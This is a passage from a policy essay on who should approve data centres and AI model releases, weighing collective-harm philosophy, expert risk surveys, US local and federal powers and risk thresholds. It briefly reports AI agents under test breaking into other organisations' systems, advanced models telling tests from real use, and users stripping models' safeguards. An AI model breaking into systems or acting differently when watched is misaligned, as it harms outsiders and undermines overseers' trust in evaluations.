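An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) supports this arithmetic, though some philosophers would object that the arithmetic misses what is wrong with contributing to a collective harm. A rescuer can join three others to save 100 trapped miners, or save ten people elsewhere on her own. If she goes elsewhere, someone else will take her place and the miners will still survive. Her share in saving the miners would be 25 lives, but she should obviously save the ten, because what matters is the difference she makes. Similarly, a town that refuses a data centre when d is 1 makes no difference to the rest of the world, however large the data centre's share of the risk.

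But Parfit also thought that an act can be wrong even if it makes no difference. Suppose two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither is excused by the fact that he would have died anyway, because together they killed him. The same could happen with AI. AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022) describes people who would not deploy a dangerous system if the choice were theirs alone, but do so because they expect others to. Each may be right about the others, and together they still cause a catastrophe that none of them wanted.

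Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that a small contribution usually matters once we take probability into account. His example is a shop that orders chickens in batches of 25. Most customers who buy one have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so each purchase adds an average of one chicken to the shop's orders. Likewise, the data centre in the invented town will almost certainly not cause a catastrophe, but its small chance of doing so amounts to 12 expected deaths a year.

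Julia Nefsky replied the same year that some collective harms have no trigger. In another of Parfit's examples, each of a thousand torturers turns up the current on a victim by an amount too small to feel. Together they cause agony, but no single turn of the dial has to make the pain noticeably worse. Nefsky's *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it, provided that the outcome could still fail to happen partly because too few people act that way.

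Kagan's account fits a pandemic, which either starts or doesn't, while Nefsky's better fits gradual harms, such as a slow concentration of power in a few AI companies. On her view, a town could have a reason to refuse even if d is 1, if there is a real chance that enough others will refuse too. The formula leaves that reason out. The strength of this reason is hard to estimate, and it weakens as the chance of joint action falls. A town that refuses for this reason should also try to persuade other towns, or the state, since its refusal doesn't reduce the danger if nobody follows.

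### How small increases add up

Marginal estimates can all be accurate and still obscure a growing risk. If each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, each increase looks small, but after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times what it was at the start. A developer that compares each model only with the last one may never examine the absolute risk, which is the total that people face.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily lead to exponential growth in risk. It says that comparing a new model with other available models can be useful, but not as the only comparison. Tests of whether AI helps people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks typically use what people could find by searching the internet as the baseline. That baseline is much steadier, though it also changes as AI-written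 material spreads online.

Towns face the same problem, since each one judges its data centre against a world that already contains all the others. An assessor should therefore report both the total risk, measured from a fixed date, and the risk that this decision adds. A risk threshold, a level set in advance above which deployment is not allowed, applies to the total. But the total alone can't show whether a particular refusal would help. For example, AI could pose a great danger to the world even if one more hospital scheduling tool adds nothing to it.

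### Releasing a model

Displacement means that people who would have misused a model use another one if it is not released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says that an open-weight model adds very little risk if it only provides what is already cheap and easy to get. It also notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with what is already available.

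Even a careful comparison on release day is not enough to estimate the risk of an open model, because people can alter the model afterwards. The framework gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step. Better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around the model's safeguards, and further training can weaken those safeguards. An assessor has to estimate the risk of the versions people are likely to make, as well as the one the developer tested.

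Suppose someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release. If the model is closed, the developer can cut off access, and the exposure lasts about a month. With open weights, which nobody can take back, it lasts as long as anybody keeps a useful copy. Two models could therefore be equally dangerous on the first day and very different over five years. This also undermines the excuse that an open model merely matches a closed one, since the developer of the closed model may later withdraw it. (The benefits of an open model are just as permanent. A hospital that runs its own copy doesn't have to worry that the developer will raise the price or shut the service down.)

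The assessor should then estimate when someone else would publish something similar. If that would take six months, holding back prevents about six months of misuse, which could be valuable if defenders use the time to repair their software. Holding back achieves much less if someone else would publish next week.

A model still poses risks when its developer holds it back. Developers often use their newest systems internally first, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that this use gets too little scrutiny. The systems also need testing, which can itself harm outsiders. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents undergoing tests had broken into the computer systems of other organisations, which had not agreed to take part. More testing can therefore add risk, and the estimate should include that risk whether or not the developer releases the model. Test results have also become less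 reassuring, because the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

### What expert judgement can add

The estimate for the invented town started from a total risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. In practice, the best available source for such a figure may be a survey of experts. One kind is the Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and see one another's answers and reasons between rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study conducted between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three rounds.

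The experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to 2030. For each risk they knew about, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that governments and organisations would add no new AI safeguards, and once assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy.

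| Average estimated chance of a catastrophe by 2030 | No new safeguards | Pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. With them, five were still above 10% and none fell below 5%.

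These estimates are very high, and there are good reasons to think they are too high. Some experts nominated themselves, and each rated only risks in their own field, so 34 to 163 people rated each risk. People who worry about a danger are more likely to study it and to answer surveys about it. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. The percentages also cannot be added together, because the categories overlap and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would occur.

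The study's definition of catastrophe is also very broad. At $10 million a life, a million deaths is a loss of $10 trillion, 100 times the study's financial threshold. An expert who expects a $100 billion wave of cybercrime and one who expects a pandemic would both put points in the top category. In forecasting tournaments that set the threshold at around 800 million deaths, estimates of the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. The 8-million-death catastrophe in the invented town example falls between those two definitions, so the study's results can't be used to estimate its probability.

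The study is more useful for deciding which paths to examine first and for answering anyone who says that no serious person worries about AI catastrophes. A council could cite it when asking a developer what a site's computing is for, but not as evidence that the site is too dangerous, because the experts were judging AI as a whole. Even the drop from 21.5% to 12% is their estimate of what a broad effort by governments and organisations might achieve. The study doesn't show how much computing one site adds to the world's total or how strongly extra computing affects the risk, and the town's estimate depends on both.

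If each of the town's three inputs could be off by a factor of slightly more than two in either direction, the result could be off by a factor of ten. At the low end, 0.15 in a million, the project causes 1.2 expected deaths a year, valued at $12 million. Its services are worth $40 million, so the world gains $28 million. At the high end, 15 in a million, the project causes 120 expected deaths a year, and the world loses $1.16 billion.

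An assessor who thinks that figures of 0.15, 1.5 and 15 in a million are equally likely should use their average, about 5.6 in a million, rather than the middle figure. The 1.5 in a million for the invented town is already such an average. The world breaks even at 0.5 in a million, where the expected loss from deaths equals the value of the services. If d is below 1 and the same for services and risk, refusal helps the rest of the world when the true average is above 0.5 in a million and hurts it when the average is below.

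## Settling who decides

If the invented town held a referendum on its data centre and everyone voted for their own interests, it would pass by 17,000 votes to 3,000. Nobody outside the town would have a vote, although nearly all of the 12 expected deaths a year would happen outside it. Similarly, in real decisions each public body controls one part, such as the land or the electricity, and hardly any body has the job of weighing local effects against global ones.

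### Who holds the power now

In the United States, towns, cities and counties control land use. A council or county board usually votes on each project, but by 4 November 2026 residents had voted directly on 47 ballot measures, choosing tighter control in 46 of them.

Voters decided 41 of those measures on 3 November. They approved 27 that limited or opposed data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month pauses (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*). They defeated 13 that would have helped or endorsed data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal for extra review of certain developments. Nine of the 41 measures were non-binding and four were separate rezonings in one Ohio town, so the result is a little less sweeping than it sounds.

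Councils have also acted without a public vote. Local governments have adopted more than 300 bans and temporary pauses since 2023, most of them in 2026, according to *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026). Some are purely precautionary. Greenwood reports that Boise, Idaho, paused "mega data centers" a week after the election, although nobody had applied to build one there.

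These powers are weaker than they look, because a local government has only the authority its state gives it. In May 2026, Hill County, Texas, voted 3–2 for a one-year pause. A company with rights to buy 800 acres there sued in federal court, and the county replaced the pause with an approval process. K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) treats the repeal as a sign that Texas counties lack broad authority to stop projects altogether. Permanent bans may be even harder to defend. A court would almost certainly strike one down for excluding a lawful use of land, according to Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026), though the law varies by state.

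When a council rules on a particular permit, it also needs evidence on the record, and a court can overturn a refusal that is based on speculation. A council that refused a data centre because of a 1.5-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would therefore probably lose in court, even if its estimate was right. John Geissler described the limits of a land use hearing fairly accurately when he said that the Hermantown vote was "not about AI".

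**States** issue environmental permits and regulate electricity companies. In July, New York Governor Kathy Hochul issued Executive Order 62, which pauses discretionary environmental permits statewide for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more while a state department studies their effects on the grid, water, air and host communities. Hochul has spoken of about a year, but the order sets no deadline, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). A long study would delay a lot of computing. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) reports that the order cites nearly 12 gigawatts of requests waiting to connect to the state's grid. The study's listed topics do not include what the computers will be used for.

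**The federal government** decides what happens on its own land, even when a neighbouring town objects. In May 2026 the planning commission of Boulder City, Nevada, recommended rejecting a data centre on city land. The developer had also asked the federal Bureau of Land Management to let it replace a planned solar project nearby with a data centre. The bureau agreed in June without a public comment period or a new environmental review, according to Groetzinger's *Is the Trump administration illegally authorizing data centers on public land?* (2026), published by a group that campaigns for public lands. An appeals board halted the approval in September, and a month later the project went back to the bureau for further review. In November nearly 71% of the city's voters opposed data centres on a large area of city land. They had no vote on the federal site, where the project is still pending,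 according to KVNF's opinion piece *Trump Administration Pushes Data Centers on Public Land* (2026).

Companies have most of the power over model releases. No US federal law requires a developer to ask permission before releasing a model, so the developer decides, usually using thresholds it set itself. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not approve releases.

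**The European Commission** has stronger powers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover (or €15 million, if that is more) and, as a last resort, order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. But the Commission does not license models in advance, and a recall cannot retrieve open weights that people have already downloaded.

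The main American dispute is about pre-emption, in which a higher government's law overrides a lower one's. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House framework followed in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission argued in a proposed policy statement that some state laws already conflict with federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) explains that none of the three is a statute. Congress had not passed a pre-emption statute by the end of November.

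The leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, now wants "floor preemption", which would override weaker state laws but keep stricter ones. Her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but two of the three speakers at a panel on 1 December doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Because the bill deals with developers' duties, it would not change who makes most zoning decisions.

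### Giving a say to everyone affected

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) defends the all-affected principle, the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. A democracy has to settle who votes before it can vote on anything, so it cannot settle that by voting. Goodin argued that connected interests are what make it reasonable to group people together as voters.

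But who is affected depends on what the voters decide. A shopkeeper in Lagos faces added risk from the invented town's data centre only if the town approves it, so the town can't know before the vote whether she will be affected and should take part. Goodin concluded that the principle has to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which comes close to giving everyone a vote on everything.

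Goodin accepted this conclusion, though many people would take it as a refutation. He suggested that where a worldwide vote is impractical, the next best thing is to limit what a group may do to outsiders or to make it compensate them.

Robert Nozick had already attacked the principle on other grounds in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If four men propose to a woman, her answer will greatly affect all of them, but it would be absurd for the five to vote on it. Some decisions belong to one person, however much others care about the outcome. A town could make the same argument about its own land. But the argument doesn't extend to the global risk, because the suitors had no right to marry her, while the shopkeeper has some claim not to be killed.

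An equal vote for everyone affected would also ignore how much each of them has at stake. In the invented town, each of the 3,000 nearest residents loses $2,500 a year and each person elsewhere loses about one cent, yet the people losing a cent would decide everything. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), argue that power should be in proportion to people's stakes. Suppose that every dollar a person stands to gain or lose counts as one vote, and that people vote for their own interests:

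| Votes in the invented town's decision | For approval | Against approval |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only, one vote each | 85% | 15% |
| Everyone in the world, one vote each | almost none | almost all |
| Everyone, weighted by stake, d = 0 | 23% | 77% |
| Everyone, weighted by stake, d = 0.9 | 62% | 38% |

Weighting the votes is fairer to the neighbours, but the organisers would first need to know the displacement rate and the added risk, which are the figures people disagree about most. Nobody could run such a vote, so the table is useful mainly for showing how much the answer depends on who gets to vote.

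Under this principle, a body that represents the whole world would decide on a model release, since the people at risk live everywhere. The principle also covers people who lose out when a developer holds a model back. The hospital executive who complained about the early partner list for Mythos was in effect appealing to it.

A more modest version of the principle, which gives people a say without a vote, is much easier to apply. For example, people could have the right to see the evidence, speak before the decision and appeal afterwards. The town of Salix could have given the Winnebago Tribe all these rights without moving its boundary. Eight billion people cannot all speak at a hearing, but a public official could be appointed to argue for them.

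### Leaving it to the lowest competent level

Subsidiarity is the rule that the lowest competent level of government should decide. It is part of the European Union's founding treaties. Outside the policy areas reserved for the Union, it acts only if its member states cannot achieve the aim well enough themselves. The rule favours local decisions, but only where a local body can deal with the problem.

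For a data centre, this means that different levels of authority should judge different effects. The town can judge noise and traffic. Water may come from a river or aquifer that several towns share, so a regional authority is the lowest body that can prevent overuse. Electricity needs a state regulator or grid operator. The town is not competent to judge the global risk, because it has no experts on it and cannot stop the next town from accepting the project. But the data centre is a single project, so someone has to approve or reject it as a whole.

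American governors have taken much the same position on AI in general. In November 2026 the National Governors Association asked Congress to let the federal government oversee national and international risks while states keep authority over the uses of AI they already oversee, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. On the panel that Keith describes, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, similarly favored leaving children's safety, deepfakes and fraud to the states, and catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government.

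Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, replied that companies operating nationwide can face conflicting rules. Some laws require a website to check users' ages while restricting the personal information it can use to do so. He said such conflicts cost small firms the most. Fiefia criticised a proposal to block state rules for three years, because states would not be able to respond as the technology changed.

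Floor pre-emption would answer Fiefia's worry better than it would answer Schruers's. It would also give the strictest state a great deal of influence, because a developer that releases the same model everywhere has to satisfy that state's rule, which then works as a national one. That may be a good thing if Congress does nothing, but it is not really subsidiarity, because voters in the other states never chose the rule.

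For a catastrophic risk, the federal government is also too low a level. An open-weight model released in California reaches people in Kenya just as easily as people in Utah. The lowest competent level would be a worldwide body with power over releases, and none exists, so the rule, applied strictly, assigns the decision to nobody. The best available substitute is a national government or the European Commission, and agreements between them would help.

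### Leaving it to experts or companies

Experts can find out things that voters cannot. An engineer can calculate how loud a cooling system will be at the nearest bedroom, and a specialist can test whether a model helps people make weapons. Delegating these questions works well if the experts are independent. Fiefia pointed out that companies may choose and pay their own auditors. On the same panel, Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI.

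However, expertise does not settle how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. A toxicologist can estimate how many people a factory's fumes will make ill, but knows no better than anyone else whether the jobs are worth that harm. With AI catastrophes, even the estimates are in dispute. An expert body should therefore publish its estimates with their ranges, and apply a limit on risk set by elected politicians.

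Leaving the decision to a company has advantages. Anthropic knew more than any regulator about what Mythos could do, and it restricted access in April though no law required it to. A regulator might have taken months to reach the same decision. But a company earns the revenue from a release and would bear only a tiny part of the harm from a catastrophe, so its judgement can fail just when the financial pressure is greatest. If a county has no power to refuse a data centre, the company picks the site and the neighbours can only complain or sue.

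The number of companies makes this worse. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose that ten developers could each release a model whose harms outweigh its benefits. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one releases it is:

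1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

Nine careful developers don't help if the tenth is wrong. Their mistakes are probably not fully independent, since they read the same research and run similar tests, and that would reduce the 65%. But when nobody can take back a release, the most optimistic developer still decides for everyone.

### Why refusing and approving are different

The same arithmetic applies to towns. If a company needs only one town to host its data centre, and each of ten possible towns has a 90% chance of refusing, the chance that at least one accepts is again 65%.

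A town that refuses a data center is withholding its own land and water. Its residents avoid the noise and the loss of water, and other towns remain free to build. People who would have used the computing lose something they hoped for, but they usually had no right to that town's land.

Approval is different because it exposes outsiders to risk. The residents can accept the noise for themselves, and a majority can perhaps accept it for the town, but they cannot consent to a risk of death on behalf of the shopkeeper in Lagos. The 17,000 votes in favour would settle whether the town wants the tax revenue, but not whether the rest of the world should face 12 more expected deaths a year.

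Approval on local grounds is therefore incomplete. Some body that represents the people outside should also approve the project or set rules that it meets. Every outsider need not personally agree, since that standard would forbid even driving a car, which puts others at small risk. Whether small risks need individual consent is a separate dispute. A national government can approve a project for its own citizens, but it has no better claim than the town to consent for foreigners.

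The difference between refusing and approving shrinks as the displacement rate rises. If d is 0.9, the town's approval adds 1.2 expected deaths a year rather than 12. Refusal can also harm outsiders, such as the people who live where the project goes instead, or hospitals that need a defensive tool its developer is holding back. These harms are good reasons to criticise some refusals, but they don't show that a town needs outsiders' permission to keep its land as it is.

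### When many refusals add up

Supporters of data centres can reply that a few hundred towns, each deciding only for itself, are together making national policy. The familiar comparison is housing, where each suburb has its reasons for refusing a block of flats, but the refusals together cause a shortage that nobody voted for. Some states responded by overriding local zoning. In Reason's *Federalism will save the data centers* (2026), Christian Britschgi thinks states are unlikely to do the same for something as unpopular as data centres. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026), the journalist Matthew Yglesias sees the opposition as the usual resistance to large construction, much like the resistance to solar farms and apartment buildings.

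So far the refusals may have had little effect. The 300 or more local bans have delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The industry expects to bring 38 gigawatts online in 2027, so the delayed projects equal about 6% of that year's growth. Data Center Watch's count of 75 blocked or delayed projects in three months is far higher, but it covers local opposition of every kind, including protests that led a developer to withdraw. Bans also miss many projects because they do not apply to sites that already have zoning or have started construction, as Carolina Journal explains. Their effect could grow in a few years, when the already approved projects run out.

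If hundreds of local refusals add up to a policy that nobody chose, thousands of approvals do too. KVNF's writer cites a map of more than 2,000 large data centres that are operating, under construction or proposed, and argues that these local land-use decisions together amount to a national transformation.

Americans might also accept a policy of building less. Pew Research Center's *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers* (2026) reports that, in the summer of 2026, 60% of adults said they would be not too or not at all comfortable with a new data centre in their area, and only 7% said they would be extremely or very comfortable. People who lived near a data centre had similar views to people who did not. But the question was about their own area, and someone could dislike the idea of a data centre nearby and still want the country to have more of them.

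The best response to both complaints is for a state or national legislature to decide openly how much computing it wants and on what conditions. It could then override a town's refusal if there really were too few sites, but only after giving the town a hearing and publishing its reasons. The Bureau of Land Management did neither when it approved the site near Boulder City, and the city attorney told reporters that the city had not been consulted.

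Some infrastructure needs the opposite protection, from local vetoes, because a single refusal could block it. If a transmission line has to cross ten towns and each independently has a 90% chance of accepting it, the chance that all ten accept is only 35%. Giving every town a veto would stop most long power lines, so governments let utilities take land for them, with compensation. Jefferson Public Radio reports that opposition to a data centre in Coweta County, Georgia, surged after Georgia Power moved to take roughly 300 properties for a power line.

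### Asking a small group of citizens

A referendum gives everyone a vote but no time to study the question. An alternative is to choose a small group of ordinary people, give them weeks or months to review the evidence, and ask them for a recommendation.

Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried this in 1976. Harvard University wanted to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which joins genetic material from different organisms. Some scientists feared that a new organism could escape and cause disease, and Harvard's own biologists were divided. After two hearings, the city council paused the riskier experiments. The city manager then appointed a review board of eight residents from outside the field, including a nurse, a doctor, an engineer and a former city councillor.

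The board spent more than 100 hours on the question. It heard from both sides and held a session where opposing scientists questioned each other. In January 1977 its members unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the federal guidelines, with added local safeguards such as health monitoring for laboratory workers and a city committee to oversee the work. The council made the recommendations law the following month.

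The Cambridge case is good evidence that people without specialist training can reach a workable decision on a technical risk in about half a year, but weaker evidence that their decision was right. The feared disaster never happened, but it did not happen in cities without a review board either. The board also represented only Cambridge, although an escaped organism could have spread far beyond it. This was more tolerable because federal experts had already set minimum rules for federally funded research, and the city only added to them. A town considering a data centre has no comparable national rules on what the computers may do. It also has less to inspect, since the company can change what it runs there at any time.

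Taiwan's example is more recent and much larger. In 2024 its internet filled with fraudulent advertisements in which AI-generated copies of public figures recommended investments and cures. Audrey Tang, digital minister at the time, described the government's response in a speech at Oxford. The organisers texted 200,000 people at random, and a lottery chose 447 participants to match the country's demographics. They met online in 44 rooms of about ten people to discuss how platforms should verify advertisers and who should be liable for losses from deepfakes. AI systems transcribed the discussion and summarised the arguments. 85% of participants endorsed the main package of recommendations, and the rest said they could live with it.

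Tang says that scam advertisements impersonating real people fell by 94% within a year, and credits the deliberation. All of these figures come from the organisers, and the last one does not show that deliberation caused the fall. That July, Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law requiring large platforms to verify their advertisers, which might have worked just as well if ministers had written it alone. The participants matched the population in age and region, but they may have been unusually willing to discuss policy with strangers. The high level of agreement is more impressive, though agreement is easier to reach on scam advertisements, which hardly anyone favours. A data centre benefits some residents at the expense of others, such as those living next to its generators, and deliberation does not remove that conflict.

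If the invented town chose a panel of 40 by lottery, about six members would come from the 3,000 nearest residents. The others could outvote them, but would have to hear them first. Nobody on the panel would speak for the rest of the world. In 2021, the Global Assembly used a wider lottery to bring together 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change, but it had no power over any government. For now, a citizens' panel suits local effects better than global risk. On global risk, it could advise a national regulator on how much to accept.

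### Matching each effect to a decision-maker

No single principle gives a good answer for every effect, so it makes more sense to divide the authority. A project would need approval from each body in the table for the effects in its row, which is slower than a single vote. To limit the delay, the bodies could share evidence and review the project at the same time. The table describes who should have the authority, and several rows would require new laws.

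| Effect | Who should approve | Who should be consulted | Who should hold a veto | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, traffic and use of land | Town or county | Nearest residents, including those outside the boundary | The town, unless a state legislature overrides it openly | Whether the nearest residents need their own veto, since the rest of the town can outvote them |
| Water and air pollution | Regional or state regulator | Everyone who shares the water or lives downwind, including tribes | The regulator, and anyone with a legal right to the water | Whether a town may accept harm that mostly reaches its neighbours |
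| Electricity supply and bills | State utility regulator | Grid operator and customers | The regulator | Whether one state may refuse computing that serves the whole country |
| Global risk from added computing | National government, under international agreements where they exist | Independent experts and other governments | The national government | Whether a town may also refuse on this ground, and whether any government can consent for foreigners |
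| Release of a closed model with dangerous abilities | National regulator or the European Commission | The developer, outside testers and likely users such as hospitals | The regulator | Whether regulators know enough, and whether delay does more harm than release |
| Release of open weights with dangerous abilities | Several governments acting together | Independent researchers, and users who depend on open models | Any of the main governments involved | Whether one government should be able to deny a model to everyone |
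| Adoption of a restricted system by a hospital or utility | The institution, within the developer's terms | Patients or customers, and staff | The developer or a national regulator, if a leak could harm outsiders | Whether a private company should choose which institutions get protection |

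## Setting limits that benefits cannot override

If a national regulator judged the invented town's data centre by adding up the rest of the world's gains and losses, the company would have good reason to exaggerate the gains. The project costs the world a net $80 million a year, but it would appear to break even if the company forecast that its services were worth $120 million instead of $40 million, and the forecast would be hard to disprove.

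Many safety regulators therefore work in two stages. They first rule out anything too dangerous, whatever its benefits, then weigh only the options that remain. They decide what is too dangerous using risk thresholds, which they set before anyone estimates the risk of a particular project.

American air-quality law is an unusually strict example. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the US Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider costs when it sets national air-quality standards. The agency must set them at a level that protects public health with an adequate margin of safety. States can consider costs later, when they choose how to meet the standards.

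### Three bands of risk

British safety regulators sort risks into three bands. In the top band, a risk is unacceptable, and the operator has to reduce it or stop, except in extraordinary circumstances. In the bottom band, it is broadly acceptable. In the middle band, it is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means the operator has to keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost grossly more than the harm it would prevent. This test of gross disproportion goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal miner killed in an underground collapse.

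Suppose the town's data centre were in the middle band, and checking who rents its computers would halve the added risk. The checks would prevent six expected deaths a year, a benefit valued at $60 million. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would justify them only if they cost less than that. If the regulator counts a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the company must pay for the checks even if they cost as much as $180 million. The choice of multiple leaves a lot of room for judgement, and British regulators have used multiples from about two to ten, with higher ones for greater dangers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, report complaints that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

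For UK nuclear plants, as Koessler and colleagues report, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million per plant-year. (A plant-year is one plant operating for one year.)

American aviation guidance sets limits per flight-hour instead. A failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of at most 1 in a billion per flight-hour. For a plane that flies 3,000 hours a year, this allows about a 3 in a million chance of each such failure per year.

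According to European guidance, the aviation figure is based on past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of them came from faults in the plane's systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one such accident per 10 million hours. They assumed that a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share of the total. The figure of 100 is arbitrary, as the guidance acknowledges, but the method of setting a total limit and dividing it is useful wherever many small risks add up.

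### At least as safe as what exists

French railways have used a rule that doesn't require choosing a numerical risk limit. A new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one, though it can be worse in one respect if it is better in another. Applied strictly to AI models, the rule would prevent risk from building up, as it would if each release were 10% riskier than the last.

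The rule works best when something new replaces something old. The town's data centre would be an addition, so it could be as safe as every existing data centre and still cause 12 expected deaths a year. The rule also permits whatever risk the existing system poses, which may be far too high.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a related principle, "globally at least equivalent", under which a new risk is acceptable if somebody reduces risk elsewhere by at least as much. For example, the company could pay for disease monitoring that cuts the invented 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a pandemic by at least 0.15%. Expected deaths would then be no higher than before. The regulator would need good evidence that the monitoring worked and that nobody would have paid for it anyway.

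### Why a limit for each person is not enough

The town's data centre adds 1.5 in a billion to each person's yearly chance of death. UK nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of 1 in a million, more than 600 times higher, as broadly acceptable, and many other regulators also use that figure. By this standard the project is extremely safe, even though it causes 12 expected deaths a year.

Limits on each person's risk suit hazards that threaten a limited number of people. If 100,000 people live around a nuclear plant and each faces a 1-in-a-million annual risk of being killed by it, one of them dies every ten years on average. If all 8 billion people face the same risk, an average of 8,000 die each year.

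Regulators often set separate limits on events that kill many people at once. They draw a line on a graph to show the highest yearly frequency allowed for events that kill at least a given number of people, and the line falls as that number rises. An industry might be allowed a small accident once a century but a disaster only once in a million years.

Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of such limits for events that kill 1,000 people. The table scales three of them to the 8 million deaths in the invented catastrophe by making each limit 8,000 times stricter.

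| Limit on yearly frequency | For 1,000 deaths | Scaled to 8 million deaths | The town's added risk of 1.5 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: acceptable below | 1 in a million | 1 in 8 billion | 12,000 times the limit |
| UK, transport of dangerous substances: unacceptable above | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 80 million | 120 times the limit |
| Switzerland, fixed installations and tunnels: unacceptable above | 1 in a billion | 1 in 8 trillion | 12 million times the limit |

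The project's risk exceeds all three limits. It would exceed the most lenient one even if the true risk were a tenth of the estimate. Tightening the limits in proportion to the number of deaths treats one disaster that kills 8 million people as no worse than 8,000 disasters that kill 1,000 each. Some regulators tighten their limits faster than that, partly because a society may not recover from a very large disaster.

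These results should not be taken too literally, because the regulators were thinking of chemical spills and tunnel fires rather than pandemics. Even a data centre a hundredth of the size would slightly exceed the UK's upper limit if its risk were proportional to its size. Applied this way, the limit would forbid nearly every large data centre in the world. That could be a sensible precaution or a reason to reject the limit, depending mostly on whether computing adds as much risk as the invented figures assume.

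A regulator also has to decide whether to allow for displacement. With a displacement rate of 0.9, approving the project adds only 0.15 in a million to the risk. That figure is a poor basis for a limit because, as Koessler and colleagues warn, allowing for competitors' future systems could make every developer reckless.

If each site is judged separately, a company could split a large project into ten smaller ones that each pass. A national regulator can prevent this by setting one risk limit for all AI computing and giving each site a share, much as aviation regulators divided a total risk limit among 100 possible failures. American rocket-launch rules once allowed a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, close to the earlier total of 90.

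### Limits that protect the neighbours

Local people need limits that specifically protect them, because when everyone's gains and losses are added together, a half-cent gain for each of billions of people outweighs the $12 million loss to the 3,000 nearest residents. Even if only the town is counted, the $30 million in tax revenue outweighs that loss.

Air-quality standards are the most developed local limits. The US standard for nitrogen dioxide, for example, is an average of 100 parts per billion over an hour, with a small allowance for exceptional days. If the data centre's generators would cause a breach, the town's $18 million net gain should not count in the project's favour until the company has fixed the problem. The council can then weigh the gain against the remaining harm, since air that meets the standard can still make some people ill.

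In Memphis, xAI ran gas turbines without an air permit, which shows that limits also need enforcement. A council could require air monitoring at the nearest homes and an agreement to switch generators off when readings are too high. It could set similar limits for night-time noise and for the water level in nearby wells.

Minimum standards can also protect outsiders from local decisions. A hospital that wants access to Mythos might have to show that it can keep the system secure, however much its patients would benefit.

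### How AI developers set their limits

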